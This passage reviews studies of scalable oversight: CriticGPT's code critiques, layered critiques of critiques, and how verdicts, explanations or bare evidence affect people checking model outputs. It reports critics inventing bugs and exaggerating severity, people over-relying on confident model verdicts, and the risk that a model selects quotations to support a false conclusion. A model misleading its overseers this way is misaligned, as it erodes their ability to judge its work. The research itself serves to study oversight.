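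Reviewers with CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. People contributed mainly by removing false or petty complaints. CriticGPT alone made the most of these complaints, reviewers alone made the fewest, and reviewers with CriticGPT fell in between, so its help led people to report some invented bugs as well as more real ones.

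In one published example, CriticGPT found a security hole in a function written by ChatGPT, but it also exaggerated the seriousness of some ordinary lines of code. The function was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. A reader without enough experience to tell the valid comment from the exaggerated ones could misjudge how bad the code was.

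McAleese and colleagues found that critiques listing more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They built a way to adjust the length of the list but did not know which length would be best for users. Long lists also take time to read. In the training data, the average model critique had 310 tokens, compared with 396 for the answer it criticized and 126 for a human critique. For code this short, there is nearly as much to read in the model's critique as in the code.

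CriticGPT also found problems in mostly non-code answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. However, the 6% comes from a general sample, whereas the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. Some of the difference would therefore have appeared even if the second raters had never seen the critiques.

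#### Choosing the correct program in 20 minutes

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which each verdict could be marked right or wrong. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems. One solution in each pair passed the problem's automatic tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct. They could not run the code but could read a model's critique of each solution.

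The critiques did not help significantly, even though people did worse as the problems got harder, which left plenty of room for improvement. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version, was too weak for these problems. They had to sample the model many times to get any correct solutions, but they drew only one critique for each solution, and the critic could not spot the remaining bugs.

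The same laboratory found that critiques helped people write fuller reviews in 50 minutes, but did not find that they helped people choose the right program in 20. The two experiments also differ in the critic, the difficulty of the code and whether people could run it, so the shorter time may not explain the different results. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who list more flaws will also reach better verdicts. McAleese and colleagues state that they make this assumption and lacked the resources to test it.

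### Critiques of critiques

If critiques are too hard to check, another person or model could criticize them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 Chinese graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. The tests included 64 reading questions from an English exam for university students, with passages of 400 to 450 words, and 64 from the Chinese university entrance exam.

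At the first stage, people answered a question on their own. At the next, they saw two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. People at later stages also saw two critiques from the stage before. Each question had a 20-minute limit, which the researchers enforced loosely through deadlines for batches of work.

| What people had besides the question | English: accuracy | English: minutes | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: minutes |
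|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.1% | 18.4 | 71.6% | 17.8 |
| Two answers | 58.1% | 17.0 | 78.7% | 13.9 |
| Two answers and two critiques | 60.9% | 15.8 | 84.4% | 10.3 |
| The same, and two critiques of those critiques | 67.2% | 14.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

Accuracy rose at every stage and the last reader's time fell, but that reader relied on other people's work. An English question that reached the third row had taken five people about 87 minutes in total. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the result with a majority vote of five people who had each answered alone, which was right on 55.8% of questions in English and 79.7% in Chinese. The critiques of critiques were about five points better in both, or three questions out of 64. That difference could easily be chance in either test alone, though they found an advantage in all five subjects they tried.

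When models wrote the answers and critiques, people's accuracy did not keep rising with each layer. On a harder English reading test, people answered 34.4% of the questions correctly without help and 59.4% with two answers from a small version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With the model's critiques as well, they answered 67.2% correctly. A further layer of critiques lowered the figure to 64.1%, slightly below the model's own score of 64.8%. Accuracy also fell at this stage on mathematics questions, from 56.3% to 54.7% with the small model and from 70.3% to 65.6% with a larger one.

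Each drop is only one to three questions, so they do not prove that the extra layer did harm, but all three are in the same direction. Wen and colleagues found that the models were much better at answering questions than at criticizing critiques, so by that stage people may have been reading extra comments that gave them no new information.

### Verdicts, explanations and bare evidence

Besides writing a critique, a model can help someone check a text by giving its verdict, explaining that verdict, or only showing the evidence. Si and colleagues had found that people given a wrong explanation from ChatGPT were less accurate than people given no help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared ten kinds of help for checking individual sentences from the company's Gemini models. Checking even this short material meant searching the web,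 and people managed about 25 sentences an hour.

Without help, 475 people judged whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. A model that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. Giving people help from a more accurate model is therefore not enough, because anyone who simply accepted its verdicts would do better than most people do without help.

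Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people only the sentences on which the model was least confident. On these 280 sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Using human judgments for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave people different parts of the model's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing its verdict, confidence and explanation made people follow the model too often when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the model was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. With this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right about 85% of the time on the sentences they handled. The unaided judgments used for comparison came from an earlier round, so practice may account for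 some of the improvement.

As people got better at the task with practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer lowered their accuracy. Most studies of this kind test each person in a single session and would miss this change. Saunders and colleagues showed readers the model's helpfulness score next to each critique, similar to the confidence scores that made people over-rely on the model in 2025, but they did not test the critiques without the scores.

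Explanations seem to mislead people less when they stay close to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, the explanations quoted relevant parts of the evidence and described how they led to the model's verdict. People who saw these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw none. The researchers suggest that this format makes inconsistencies easier to notice, but warn that a model could select its quotations to support a false conclusion, as some writers did in the debate studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes the same line of research, reports that people who relied less on the system used the evidence more, often to detect persuasive but misleading explanations. Cautious people may be more inclined to look at evidence, so this does not show that evidence makes people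 cautious.

Access to evidence does not always prevent over-reliance either. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. The simple supervision methods that the researchers tested had no overall advantage. In the main experiment, people could do their own research online, and afterwards were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.
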